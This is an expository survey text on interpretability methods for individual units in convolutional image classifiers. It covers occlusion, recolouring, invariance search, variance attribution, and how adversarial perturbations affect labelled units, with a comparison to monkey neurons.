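A large positive entry marks content that supported the unit's response, and a negative entry marks content that reduced it. For a unit at a single position, the entry is zero wherever the square lies entirely outside the receptive field.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square over photographs and recorded the summed activity of the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure that appeared in their separate visualization of that map.

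The best size for the square is a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide for mapping a class score and chooses 35.

Covering one patch at a time can miss content that affects a unit's activation. Suppose the activation is the larger of two values, e₁ and e₂, one for each eye in a face, and both are 1. Covering either eye leaves the activation at 1, so the map is blank at both eyes even though the activation depends on them. Now suppose the activation is ReLU(e₁ + e₂ − 1), which requires both eyes. Covering either eye lowers the activation from 1 to 0. The map then shows a drop of 1 at each eye, for a total of 2, so its entries are not shares of the original activation.

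Removing content cumulatively is one way to deal with duplicates. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) did this with a network trained to recognize scenes. At each step they deleted the labelled object whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedroom images, but a wall remained in only 28% and a window in 21%. They measured the class score, but the same procedure would work for a unit.

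### How much of its receptive field a unit uses

Zhou and colleagues also used occlusion to measure receptive fields. They compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and the other on 2.4 million photographs of places. From a collection of 200,000 images, they selected those that activated each unit most strongly.

They covered each image with an 11 × 11 patch of random pixels, moving it three pixels at a time, which gave about 5,000 covered copies per image. They then centred each image's map on the position where the unit had been most active, and averaged the maps. The table gives the widths in pixels, with the spread between units.

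| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured, places network | Measured, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling 1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| Pooling 2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| Convolution 3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| Convolution 4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| Pooling 5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

The theoretical width grows tenfold from the first row to the last, but the measured width grows only fourfold. By the fifth pooling layer, a typical unit responds noticeably to about 14% of the area that could affect it. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that the region with appreciable influence widens more slowly than the full field. The two networks were trained on different images but have almost the same widths, so architecture probably affects the width more than the subject of the training images does.

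The exact widths depend on how much a unit's response must change before a location counts as part of the field. The patch also blurs the map, because it can affect a unit even when most of the patch is outside the field. Since the maps come from the images that activate each unit most strongly, they may not describe its weaker responses.

To find out what the units responded to, Zhou and colleagues showed people 60 images per unit, each cut down to the region that activated the unit. The participants named a common theme and marked the images that didn't fit. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. Units in early layers mostly responded to colours and simple elements, while those in later layers responded more often to objects and scenes.

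By itself, occlusion can show that a unit's response to a particular image causally depends on a particular region, but not whether the unit responds to the region's colour, texture or shape, or to the object a person would name there.

### The covering patch is a new feature

A grey square hides part of the image, but it also adds four edges and a flat area. For example, the earlier edge unit has a bias of −0.05, and its weighted sum at a vertical edge is half the drop in brightness from left to right. On a plain wall with brightness 0.9, the weighted sum is 0 and the unit is off. If a square of brightness 0.5 covers part of the wall, brightness drops from 0.9 to 0.5 at the square's left border, so the weighted sum there is 0.2 and the activation is 0.15. The occlusion map then has an entry of −0.15, as if the bare wall had been suppressing the unit.

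*REVEX* (2024) lists most of the usual alternatives to a grey square. Each reduces one problem and leaves another.

| Fill | What it improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour of the covered region | Often weaker edges | A flat area, and the original colour |
| Random pixels | No flat area | A lot of fine detail |
| Blur | Weaker edges | Colours and broad shapes |
| A mask with soft edges | No sharp outline | A less precise location |
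| Inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap | A natural-looking image | Dependence on what the model invents |

Most of the evidence on fills concerns class scores. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels pushed a classifier's predictions towards unrelated classes. It proposes using a vision transformer, which processes an image as separate pieces and can leave some out. A convolutional filter can't leave pixels out, because it requires a value for every input and processes a zero like any other value.

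*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) found that greying out or blurring the main object in a photograph left the photograph three times as recognizable to classifiers as removing the object with an inpainting model did. Inpainting is now common, and *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites several medical uses, such as replacing lesions with healthy tissue. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that the choice of inpainting model, like the choice of blur, can create problems. If the model replaces a lamp with a vase of similar shape, the activation of a unit that responds to the shape will hardly change.

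*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) keeps the simple fill and adjusts each map entry by a score for how normal the covered image looks. A more direct check is to recompute the map with two or three different fills. If a unit's response drops with grey, blurred and inpainted fills, the fill is unlikely to be the cause.

### Removing the colour

Recolouring leaves everything in place and changes one property of the whole image. Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017), in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, ran thousands of photographs through VGG-19 in colour and again in greyscale. For each unit, they averaged the activation over the feature map and then over the images:

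colour sensitivity = average activation in colour − average activation in greyscale

They called a unit colour-sensitive if the absolute value of this difference was more than twice the standard deviation of the differences in the unit's layer. About 7.1% of the units in each layer met this condition, with small variations.

The threshold scales with the standard deviation of the differences in each layer, so the results don't show that colour matters equally at every depth. If every unit in a layer became half as sensitive, the standard deviation would also halve and the same units would pass. When the differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the rule selects about 4.6% of units, however large or small the differences are.

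The average colour sensitivity is more informative. Engilberge and colleagues found that it fell with depth, while units became more specific to particular classes. But this average, like neuron sensitivity, depends on the size of the activations, which may be smaller in deeper layers.

The measure can also miss units whose responses to different colours cancel out. If a unit's activation rises by 1 when colour is added to red images and falls by 1 when it is added to blue ones, the average change over equal numbers of each is zero. Conversely, the measure can pick out units that have no colour preference. A red shape on a green background of equal brightness disappears in greyscale, so a unit that responds to outlines will lose its response.

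To find out which colours the colour-sensitive units responded to, Engilberge and colleagues showed them 100 images, each filled with a single hue. Most units had one or two preferred hues, even in deep layers. One unit responded to nearly all hues except one. Some did not respond at all, presumably because they also need a shape or texture.

One deep unit responded most strongly to yellow, and the images that activated it most all showed yellow buses. Its class specificity was 0.22, on a scale where 0 means equal activity for all 20 classes and 1 means activity for a single class. If the rest of its activation was spread evenly over the other classes, buses supplied about 26% of the total. "Yellow bus" therefore describes the unit's strongest responses, but most of its activity comes from other classes. Recolouring the buses blue and other objects yellow would show how much the unit responds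 to the colour and how much to the object.

### Rotating and redrawing a curve

Some transformations, such as rotation, have a range of settings, so a researcher can measure how a unit's response changes across that range. In 2020, researchers rotated images of curves and measured the responses of ten units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that appear to detect curves, each with a different preferred orientation. Each unit responded most strongly at its preferred angle and less strongly on either side. As one unit's response fell, another's rose, so together the units covered nearly all orientations.

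The researchers studied one of these units most closely. It was active in 11% of cases, and many of the images that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so someone who looked only at those might call it a clock detector. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations. The images he classed as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation. Some of the other images contained faint curves he had missed.

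Clear curves are rare in natural photographs, and nobody has recorded each curve's angle and radius, so the researchers drew their own curves and varied one property at a time. Simple drawings raised the units' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for natural images. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness had little effect. They responded partially to straight edges and sharp angles, and more strongly as the angle became rounder.

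A drawn curve has no clock face around it, so these results show that the unit does not need a clock. Tiny changes in the angle or radius of a drawn curve also sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that the photographs had not revealed.

Drawings alone would not have been enough, since a response to a drawing doesn't show what usually activates the unit. Drawn shapes can also fail to excite a unit at all. In *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fu (2023) tried to locate the receptive fields of units in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18 using 33,984 black and white bars, much as neuroscientists do with animals. The maps became unreliable beyond the early to middle layers, where bars excited units less than natural images did. The curve study avoided this problem because the researchers already had a good idea of what to draw from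 photographs and other methods.

A response curve shows how a unit reacts to the property that the researcher varied while holding the others at chosen values. It doesn't measure the unit's response to properties that nobody thought to vary.

### Searching for changes that leave the response alone

The 2009 invariance score has the same limitation, since it requires someone to choose the transformation in advance. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, instead searched for changes that a unit tolerates. They started with several images of random noise and adjusted them together to maximize

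total activation + α · (how natural the images look) + λ · (smallest distance between any two)

The last term makes the images differ from one another. For each unit, λ is the largest value that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum found without that term. The resulting images differ as much as possible while exciting the unit almost equally.

They used the smallest distance because the average can be misleading. Suppose a unit responds to stripes wherever they lie within its receptive field. If half the images have the stripes in one position and the other half have them shifted by half a cycle, the average distance is large, but there are only two different images. Maximizing the smallest distance spreads the images over the whole cycle.

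In one layer of VGG-19, all 256 units allowed the smallest distance to at least double. Units in an identical network with random weights allowed much less variation, so training must have produced most of the tolerance. Cadena and colleagues describe two kinds of unit at opposite ends of a range:

- **Texture detectors** respond to a pattern such as a grid, wherever its lines fall. Sliding the pattern hardly affects them.
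- **Shape detectors** need a feature in a particular place, such as a circle in the lower half of the receptive field, but tolerate small distortions of it.

To score each unit's tolerance to sliding, they made a large texture and measured the unit's average response to all the crops that could be taken from it. To score its tolerance to blending, they blended the images in pairs and measured its response to the blends. Units that scored high on one tended to score low on the other, especially in the third block of layers. ResNet-50 was trained on the same photographs, but its early layers had far fewer units that tolerated sliding, so a description of VGG-19's units may not hold for another architecture.

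The search can show that a unit responds almost equally to some very different images, but not that the unit tolerates every image in between or has the same tolerance when it is only weakly active. Finding no variation is weak evidence that none exists, because gradient ascent may have missed it.

The choice of distance measure further limits what the search can find. Cadena and colleagues measured the distance between images by the activations they produce in the preceding layer. If a change to an image does not affect those activations, it adds nothing to the distance, so the search does not select for it. The results therefore mainly describe the tolerance a unit adds to that of earlier layers.

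### Several changes at once

The methods described so far change one thing at a time, but the effect of one change can depend on another. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025) applies several image transformations together and divides the variance of each unit's activation among the transformations.

Take a unit whose activation depends on whether the image is in colour and whether it is blurred:

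| | Colour | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 10 | 4 |
| Blurred | 6 | 4 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is 6. The deviations from it are 4, −2, 0 and −2, so the variance is (16 + 4 + 0 + 4)/4 = 6. It has three parts:

- **Greyscale alone.** The average is 8 in colour and 4 in greyscale, which is 2 above and 2 below the overall average. The variance from greyscale is 2² = 4.
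- **Blur alone.** The average is 7 for sharp images and 5 for blurred ones, which gives a variance of 1² = 1.
- **The interaction.** The remaining variance is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1. It arises because blur lowers the activation by 4 in a colour image but has no effect in a greyscale one.

When the original image is changed in only one way at a time, greyscale lowers the activation by 6 and blur lowers it by 4. Making both changes lowers it by only 6, which is less than the sum of the separate drops, 10.

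A factor's first-order Sobol index is the share of the variance that it explains by itself. Its total Sobol index also includes every interaction that involves it. The Shapley value divides each interaction evenly among the factors involved. It is the average amount that a factor adds to the explained variance, over all the orders in which the factors could be added. For example, if greyscale alone explains a variance of 4, blur alone explains 1, and the two together explain 6, then greyscale adds 4 when it comes first and 5 when it comes second. Its Shapley value is therefore 4.5, and blur's is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5.

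| Share of variance | Greyscale | Blur | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| Shapley value divided by the variance | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

First-order indices leave out the interaction and total indices count it twice, while the Shapley values account for it exactly once.

#### The experiment

Kharyuk and colleagues studied AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 with two sets of transformations. The first set erased a rectangle, sharpened the image, shifted it horizontally and vertically with wrap-around, converted it to greyscale, or blurred it. The second changed brightness, contrast, saturation or hue, mirrored the image, rotated it by up to 10 degrees, or blurred an elliptical region. Three more factors were the image's class, whether it came from the training or validation data, and the order of the transformations.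 For AlexNet and the first set, computing the Sobol indices required about 2.4 million altered images.

The Sobol indices and Shapley values were computed on different images. For the Sobol indices, every image received every transformation with an adjustable strength, each at a random strength. For the Shapley values, a random switch first decided whether to apply each transformation at all, which makes the strength depend on the switch. Shapley values can handle this dependence, but Sobol indices assume independence. A difference between the two results may come from the images as well as from the formulas.

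Greyscale and hue had strong effects in all three networks. The order of the transformations had a low first-order index but a high total index, so it mattered mainly through interactions. In deeper layers, the class explained more of the variance and the transformations generally explained less. Exceptions included a unit in the third of ResNet18's four stages that was still sensitive to shifts and to the blurred ellipse. Mirroring had almost no effect on accuracy but produced clear patterns of sensitivity inside the networks.

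The indices are shares of a unit's variance, so a lower index in a deeper layer does not necessarily mean that the transformation has less effect there. Suppose a transformation contributes a variance of 2 in both an early and a late layer, while the class contributes 2 in the early layer and 18 in the late one. The transformation's share falls from 50% to 10%. Similarly, a unit that barely varies can have an index of 1 for hue if hue causes all of its variation. Kharyuk and colleagues found no connection between a unit's total variance and its sensitivity to a single transformation, so readers need both the variance and the share.

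The shares also depend on the range chosen for each change. The erased rectangle covered between 2% and 33% of the image, and erasing would have had a smaller share if the maximum had been lower. The method can identify which of the chosen changes accounts for most of a unit's variation over these ranges, but not which feature the unit detects, because a unit that responds to red and a unit that responds to blue could both have a high index for hue.

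#### Masking as a check

To test whether the indices reflected something the networks use, Kharyuk and colleagues edited activations in the convolutional layers. In one version, they multiplied activations by 0, 0.5 or 1.5 at the feature-map positions most sensitive to a transformation. They measured accuracy under many such masks, first on the original images and then on transformed ones.

If the indices are right, a mask built from the blur indices should disturb the network differently when the images are blurred. The two sets of accuracies should then correlate less than when the mask and the transformation don't match. The mismatched pairs control for the general damage any mask does.

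The prediction held best for Gaussian blur, greyscale, erasing and hue, using first-order indices or Shapley values. It mostly failed for total indices, which include too many interactions to single out one transformation. Even the better measures had exceptions. The correlations for mirroring were close to 1 whichever mask was used, and the masks for different colour changes were hard to tell apart. In ResNet18, the Shapley masks for greyscale had almost no effect. Overall accuracy is a crude measure of a mask's effect, as Kharyuk and colleagues acknowledge, because a mask could change many individual predictions without changing the total.

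For each transformation, they also listed the five classes whose final-layer units were most sensitive to it. They then increased the most sensitive activations in the convolutional layers by 50% and checked whether the network's top five predictions moved towards those classes. They measured the overlap as the number of classes on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

Two random lists of five from 1,000 classes would have an average overlap of about 0.003, and most of the published values are close to that. The clearest exception is erasing in AlexNet, where the overlap reached 0.137, slightly more than one shared class per image. The five classes included screens, televisions and monitors, which resemble the blank rectangle that erasing leaves. This resemblance is a plausible explanation, but it was proposed after seeing the list, and the classes listed for many other transformations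 have no such obvious connection.

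## Whether units that seem to detect objects survive adversarial changes

If a unit's strongest responses to natural photographs are all to dogs, it may be detecting dogs or a pattern that usually accompanies them, such as fur texture. The two are hard to tell apart in natural photographs because they nearly always appear together. Occlusion and recolouring can rule out only the alternatives a researcher thinks of.

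Adversarial perturbations can help test whether a unit that seems to detect dogs is responding to the dog or to something else in the image. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a dog so slightly that people notice nothing, but a classifier now labels it a van. The dog is still visible, so a dog detector should stay active. If the unit switches off, it was responding to something that the perturbation removed. The reverse test is to perturb a photograph of a van until the classifier labels it a dog. If the unit then responds as strongly as it does to real dogs, something other than a dog can activate it.

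Even when a unit clearly fails under an adversarial change, people can disagree about whether it detects an object, just as a smoke alarm that goes off in steam still detects smoke in most kitchens. Part of the dispute is whether a unit's label has to hold for every possible image or only for the kinds of image the unit normally receives.

### Attacked birds and a bird unit

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations of why adversarial images fool a classifier. Either the units still respond to the right objects but no longer separate the classes well enough, or they stop responding to the objects they are labeled as detecting.

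The attack used all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Each image was perturbed towards each of the ten classes with the lowest predicted probability, which gave 500,000 adversarial images. Every perturbation targeted AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together, because perturbations computed against several networks are more likely to work on others. The computation balanced success against the perturbation's L2 norm, with no fixed size limit. Each network classified fewer than 0.4% of the adversarial images correctly.

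For each unit, the researchers collected the 1% of natural images and the 1% of adversarial images that activated it most. Unit 147 in VGG-16's last pooling layer responded to bird heads in natural images. Its top adversarial images showed all sorts of objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds. Adversarial images of real birds did not activate it.

To see how general this was, they counted the classes among each unit's top images. They compared the natural images' classes first with the adversarial images' original classes, which describe what the images show, and then with their target classes, which are the wrong answers. They gave related classes partial credit of exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning. The credit is 0.14 for two kinds of cat, which are two steps apart, and 0.0003 for a Persian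 cat and a wolfhound, which are four steps apart.

They also scored how concentrated each unit's natural images were in a few related classes. A bird unit scored 0.17, and a unit for yellow objects scored 0.05. Five volunteers each judged 2,000 pairs of units and agreed with the scores on 84% to 89% of the pairs.

As a unit's score rose, its top adversarial images matched its natural ones less in content and more in target class. Dong and colleagues concluded that such units are "dummy" detectors that respond to patches useful for identifying a class, not to objects or parts.

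Ranking images by activation may make this result look more extreme than it is. An attack raises the score of the target class, and an obvious way to do that is to raise the activation of units that support the class. With 500,000 images and 1,000 classes, each class is the target of 500 images on average. Images aimed at ten bird classes could therefore fill all 5,000 places in a bird unit's top 1%, even if the unit still responded fairly strongly to attacked photographs of birds. The failure to respond to attacked birds is better evidence, but the paper gives no figure for it.

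They also used two ratios to measure how far an attack moved the last convolutional layer as a whole. The first is an adversarial image's distance from real images of its original class, divided by the usual distance within that class. The second is its distance from real images of the target class, divided by the usual distance between the two classes. If an attack had no effect on the layer, both ratios would be about 1.

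| Network | Distance from original class | Distance from target class |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 |

The adversarial images' activations moved towards those of the target class but did not fully match them. A detector that compared each image's activations with those of natural images in the predicted class could tell adversarial images from natural ones, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.93.

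### How many labels disappear

In a short follow-up with the same title, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) applied Network Dissection to natural images and adversarial versions of them, and recorded the percentage of units that matched a concept. They also retrained each network on adversarial images, penalizing differences between its internal responses to the clean and adversarial versions.

| Network and training | Objects, natural | Objects, adversarial | Textures, natural | Textures, adversarial |
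|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ordinary | 17.2 | 10.2 | 13.3 | 12.1 |
| AlexNet, adversarial | 16.4 | 11.3 | 20.7 | 18.8 |
| VGG-16, ordinary | 34.6 | 6.4 | 11.9 | 2.9 |
| VGG-16, adversarial | 30.9 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 33.8 | 6.1 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 33.8 | 6.8 | 21.3 | 15.0 |

In the ordinary VGG-16, the share of units with object labels fell by four fifths and the share with texture labels by three quarters, so the problem isn't specific to objects. AlexNet kept most of its labels, although a separate FGSM attack on ImageNet photographs left both AlexNet and ResNet-18 with about 4.4% accuracy. An attack can evidently succeed without disrupting most of the labelled units, at least in a network with several more layers after them.

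Dong and colleagues conclude that retraining makes units more consistent. This holds for VGG-16 and for textures in ResNet-18, but ResNet-18's object labels disappeared almost as completely as they had before retraining.

The paper doesn't state whether each unit's firing threshold stayed fixed or was recomputed on the adversarial images. If it stayed fixed, a unit could have lost its label because it became less active everywhere, but if it was recomputed, the unit's strongest responses must have moved to other content.

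### An attack described through its labels

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) saw similar behaviour but drew a more favourable conclusion in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and labelled the units with an updated version of Network Dissection.

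The first step was to find which units each class depended on by setting one unit at a time to zero. For "ski resort", the four most important units were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing all four cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0% (chance is 50%). Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

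Next they used the Carlini–Wagner attack to make the network classify a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom. Units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds, people's heads and sofas became more active in places where the photograph showed none of these. Across 1,000 images with various target classes, the units that changed most were those most important to the original and target classes.

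If a bed unit responds to a ski slope after an attack, Dong and colleagues would call it a dummy detector. Bau and colleagues see the same response as an explanation of the classifier's mistake, because the attack adds false evidence of a bed and removes evidence of snow. The two interpretations are compatible. After the attack, the label "bed" is wrong about the photograph but still describes what the unit contributes to the classifier's answer, since the unit pushes that answer towards "bedroom" as it would for a real bed.

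The labels also match what the units detect in unfamiliar natural images, but a unit that is accurate on such images can still be easy to fool. One unit, labelled "airplane", separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from its other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, although the network had never trained on ImageNet.

The experiment on 1,000 images provides less evidence about the labels under attack than its size suggests, because it compares the changes with each unit's importance to a class, not with its label. Only the ski-resort example relates the changes to the labels. As with neuron sensitivity, we should expect some link between importance and change when an attack targets the output. The link was not guaranteed, though, since VGG-16 has three later layers where the attack could have acted instead.

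### Wheels on planes and cars

Li and colleagues' visual analysis shows a case in which units keep responding to the same part of the object but support the wrong class. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using PGD with ε = 8/255, which changed its prediction for all 8,200 test images it had classified correctly.

In clean images, unit 476 responded to the wheels and tails of planes, and unit 214 responded to the wheels of cars. When an attack made the network classify planes as cars, unit 476 responded to almost nothing, and unit 214 responded to the planes' wheels. When an attack made it classify cars as planes, unit 214 stopped responding, and unit 476 responded to the cars' wheels. After each attack, a unit still responded to the wheels, but it was the one that supported the wrong class.

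Part of this pattern follows from the architecture. ResNet-18 computes each class score as a weighted sum of the units' average activations (plus a constant), so an attack from "plane" to "car" has to weaken support for one or strengthen support for the other. It is more informative that unit 214 became active at the wheels and not in the sky, because the architecture does not require this.

Li and colleagues also looked for units that an attack affects without changing their average activation much. They copied one small square at a time from the attacked image into the clean one and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell. This gave a map of where the perturbation lowers that probability, which they compared with the region where each unit is active.

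The comparison revealed unit 403, whose contribution to the class score hardly changed when an attack made the network classify a cat as a dog. But the unit's active region moved from the cat's face to its feet. When an attack made the network classify a dog as a cat, the region moved from the feet to the face. A measure based on average activation would have missed this unit.

They repeated the analysis on photographs of scenes, where the attack fooled a larger ResNet-18 on 12,298 of the roughly 19,700 images it had classified correctly. In unaltered images of operating rooms, unit 169 responded mostly to hands and the operating table. After an attack that changed the network's answer to "clean room", the unit responded mostly to surgical gowns, which could plausibly appear in either place.

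These cases show what can happen but not how often, because the researchers chose images with unusually large changes in probability or unusually small perturbations, then picked units from the top of a ranking. The locations are also approximate, since receptive fields in a ResNet are so large that activity above the feet could depend partly on pixels elsewhere.

### Attacking one unit at a time

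All these attacks were designed to change the classifier's answer, so they changed a unit only to the extent that doing so helped change the answer. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) targeted individual units and compared them with neurons in a monkey's brain.

For a unit with response r to an image x, they define its sensitivity at that image as the largest change that any perturbation within an L2 limit can cause:

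s(x, ε) = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

They average this over images and divide by σ, the standard deviation of the unit's responses to many clean images:

normalized sensitivity = average of s(x, ε) / σ

Suppose a unit's responses to clean photographs have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the worst perturbation changes its response by 5 on average. Its normalized sensitivity is 5/0.5, or 10. If responses follow a bell curve, the unit's responses to two randomly chosen photographs differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. So a normalized sensitivity above 1.1 means the perturbation changes the unit's response more than swapping the photograph for a different one would.

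Dividing by σ puts spikes per second and artificial activations on the same scale. It also avoids the problem that nearly empty maps cause for the sensitivity ratio, because σ comes from many images rather than one. However, a unit that is almost always silent can still score high because its σ is small.

The perturbations are tiny. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel from black to white has an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.73. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 (ε = 1), spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by about 0.7 on the 0–255 scale. When the researchers showed people pairs of images and asked whether they were identical, people answered correctly 51% of the time at ε = 1, compared with 50% for guessing.

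#### The networks

The artificial units came from the last layer before the classifier, where each feature map is averaged into one number. For each unit and image, Guo and colleagues ran PGD from 100 random starts, with 250 steps each, and kept the largest change.

In an ordinary ResNet-50, the perturbations moved units by an average of more than ten times their normal variation. Units moved far less in a ResNet-50 and a wider version of it that were both adversarially trained against L2 perturbations with ε = 3.

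#### The monkey

PGD needs a gradient, which backpropagation can't compute through a brain, so the researchers attacked a model of the brain and improved the model as they went. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. Each electrode picked up spikes from several neurons.

1. They predicted the responses of the 21 sites with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an extra output for each site.
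2. They used PGD on this model to find perturbations that should raise or lower each site's response.
3. They showed the monkey the clean and perturbed images for 100 milliseconds each and counted the spikes.
4. They retrained the model on the new recordings and repeated the process the next day with new images.

After six days, the sites were still about ten times less sensitive than the ordinary ResNet-50's units, but slightly more sensitive than the adversarially trained units. The second comparison is surprising because most researchers had assumed that the brain's responses were much more stable than any network's.

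The figures for the monkey are lower bounds, because a perturbation computed on an imperfect model causes less change than one computed on a perfect model would. Between the second and sixth days, the measured change at ε = 1 grew 2.7-fold as the model improved. Gaussian noise of the same size had much less effect, which may be why earlier experiments with random changes missed the sensitivity.

The researchers also chose a calculation that tends to underestimate the change. They counted a change in spike count as positive if it went in the direction that the previous day's model had predicted and as negative otherwise, then averaged these values. Averaging absolute differences would show a change where there was none, because spike counts vary even when the same image appears twice. If a count randomly rises or falls by 5, the average absolute change is 5, but the signed average is about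 0. A wrong prediction about a real change also lowers the result.

Better attacks could therefore only raise the monkey's figures and widen the adversarially trained units' small lead. The comparison with ordinary units is less secure. The true gap may be smaller than tenfold, since better attacks could raise the monkey's figures. Saturation might also hold down those figures for larger perturbations, because a neuron's firing rate has an upper limit and a ReLU unit's activation does not.

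#### Turning a non-preferred image into a preferred one

Each site responded strongly to some categories of photograph and hardly at all to others. Guo and colleagues took images from a category that a site did not prefer, such as dogs for one site, and perturbed them to raise the site's response.

A perturbation of about ε = 2.5 was enough to make that site respond as strongly as it did to its preferred images. The caption of their chart gives an average of 4.0 over 17 sites, while the main text gives slightly over 2.5. Even a perturbation of 4.0, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by less than three grey levels. At ε = 10, the perturbed images produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the sites' favourite categories, and they did not usually look like those categories.

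Guo and colleagues conclude that a single site's preference for a category is not stable, and that "object detector" is an inadequate description of such neurons. This extends the argument about dummy detectors to the brain, with perturbations aimed at the responses themselves. It also weakens one defence of artificial units, because the failure can't be blamed entirely on a flaw peculiar to artificial networks.

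Monkeys and people still seem to recognize objects reliably. The researchers suggest that recognition may be less robust than it appears, or that the brain corrects errors by combining signals from many neurons or at a later stage. The second explanation is plausible because each perturbation was designed to change the response of one site, so a later stage that draws on thousands of neurons might be barely affected. An attack on all of them at once could have a larger effect. The recordings come from 21 sites in one animal, so the exact comparison with adversarially trained networks needs repeating.

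### Single units or directions across units

If recognition depends on many units together, a single unit may be the wrong thing to label. A layer with 512 units represents an image as a list a of 512 activations. A direction is a list v of 512 weights, and the image's value along it is the weighted sum v·a. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions in the activations of a convolutional network trained on MNIST and of AlexNet. For each unit or direction, they looked at the images that produced the highest values. One AlexNet unit responded most strongly to white flowers, and another to round green or yellow objects. Values along one random direction were highest for white dogs, and along another for dogs with brown heads. The random directions seemed just as meaningful as the units, so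 the researchers argued that meaning belongs to the whole space of activations rather than to individual units.

This evidence is informal. It consists of four units and four random directions from AlexNet, and people are good at finding something in common among a handful of pictures. The main reply comes from Network Dissection, where random mixtures of a layer's units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the units themselves. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites that result as showing that units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. It also mentions a different doubt, that removing units selective for one class harms overall accuracy no more than removing other units. This is probably because the harm falls mostly on one class. In the ski-resort experiment, removing 20 units nearly destroyed accuracy on one class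 but had little effect on the average over all 365.

Units do better than random directions, but a search can find directions that do better still. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped similar patterns of activation in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and used the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each unit and direction by how similar the five images that activated it most strongly looked to one another. The directions scored higher than the layer's 256 single units, and this largely held in three sets of brain recordings.

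The score is somewhat biased towards this method, because images near the centre of a group have similar activations by construction and so are likely to look alike. The layer is also early, with features simpler than dogs or beds. Still, the result is consistent with the reply to Szegedy and colleagues, since units can be more meaningful than random directions but less meaningful than well-chosen ones.

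#### Overlapping features as a cause of vulnerability

One explanation for features spread across units is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two units could represent three features with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the second and third features each rise by 0.2, the value along the first feature's direction falls by 0.2, even though the first feature has not changed. In ordinary images few features are active at once, so this interference stays small and a negative bias can remove much of it.

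Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit this interference. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and a perturbation raises each of the 100 by 0.05. The target's value then rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. The worst case for a single filter follows the same arithmetic, with pixels instead of features. Interference would also explain how a "bed" unit can respond to a ski slope, since a perturbation could raise many unrelated features that share the unit.

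Their best evidence comes from small artificial networks that have only 20 units to represent 100 known features. When they made the features rarer, the networks represented more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the overlap between features.

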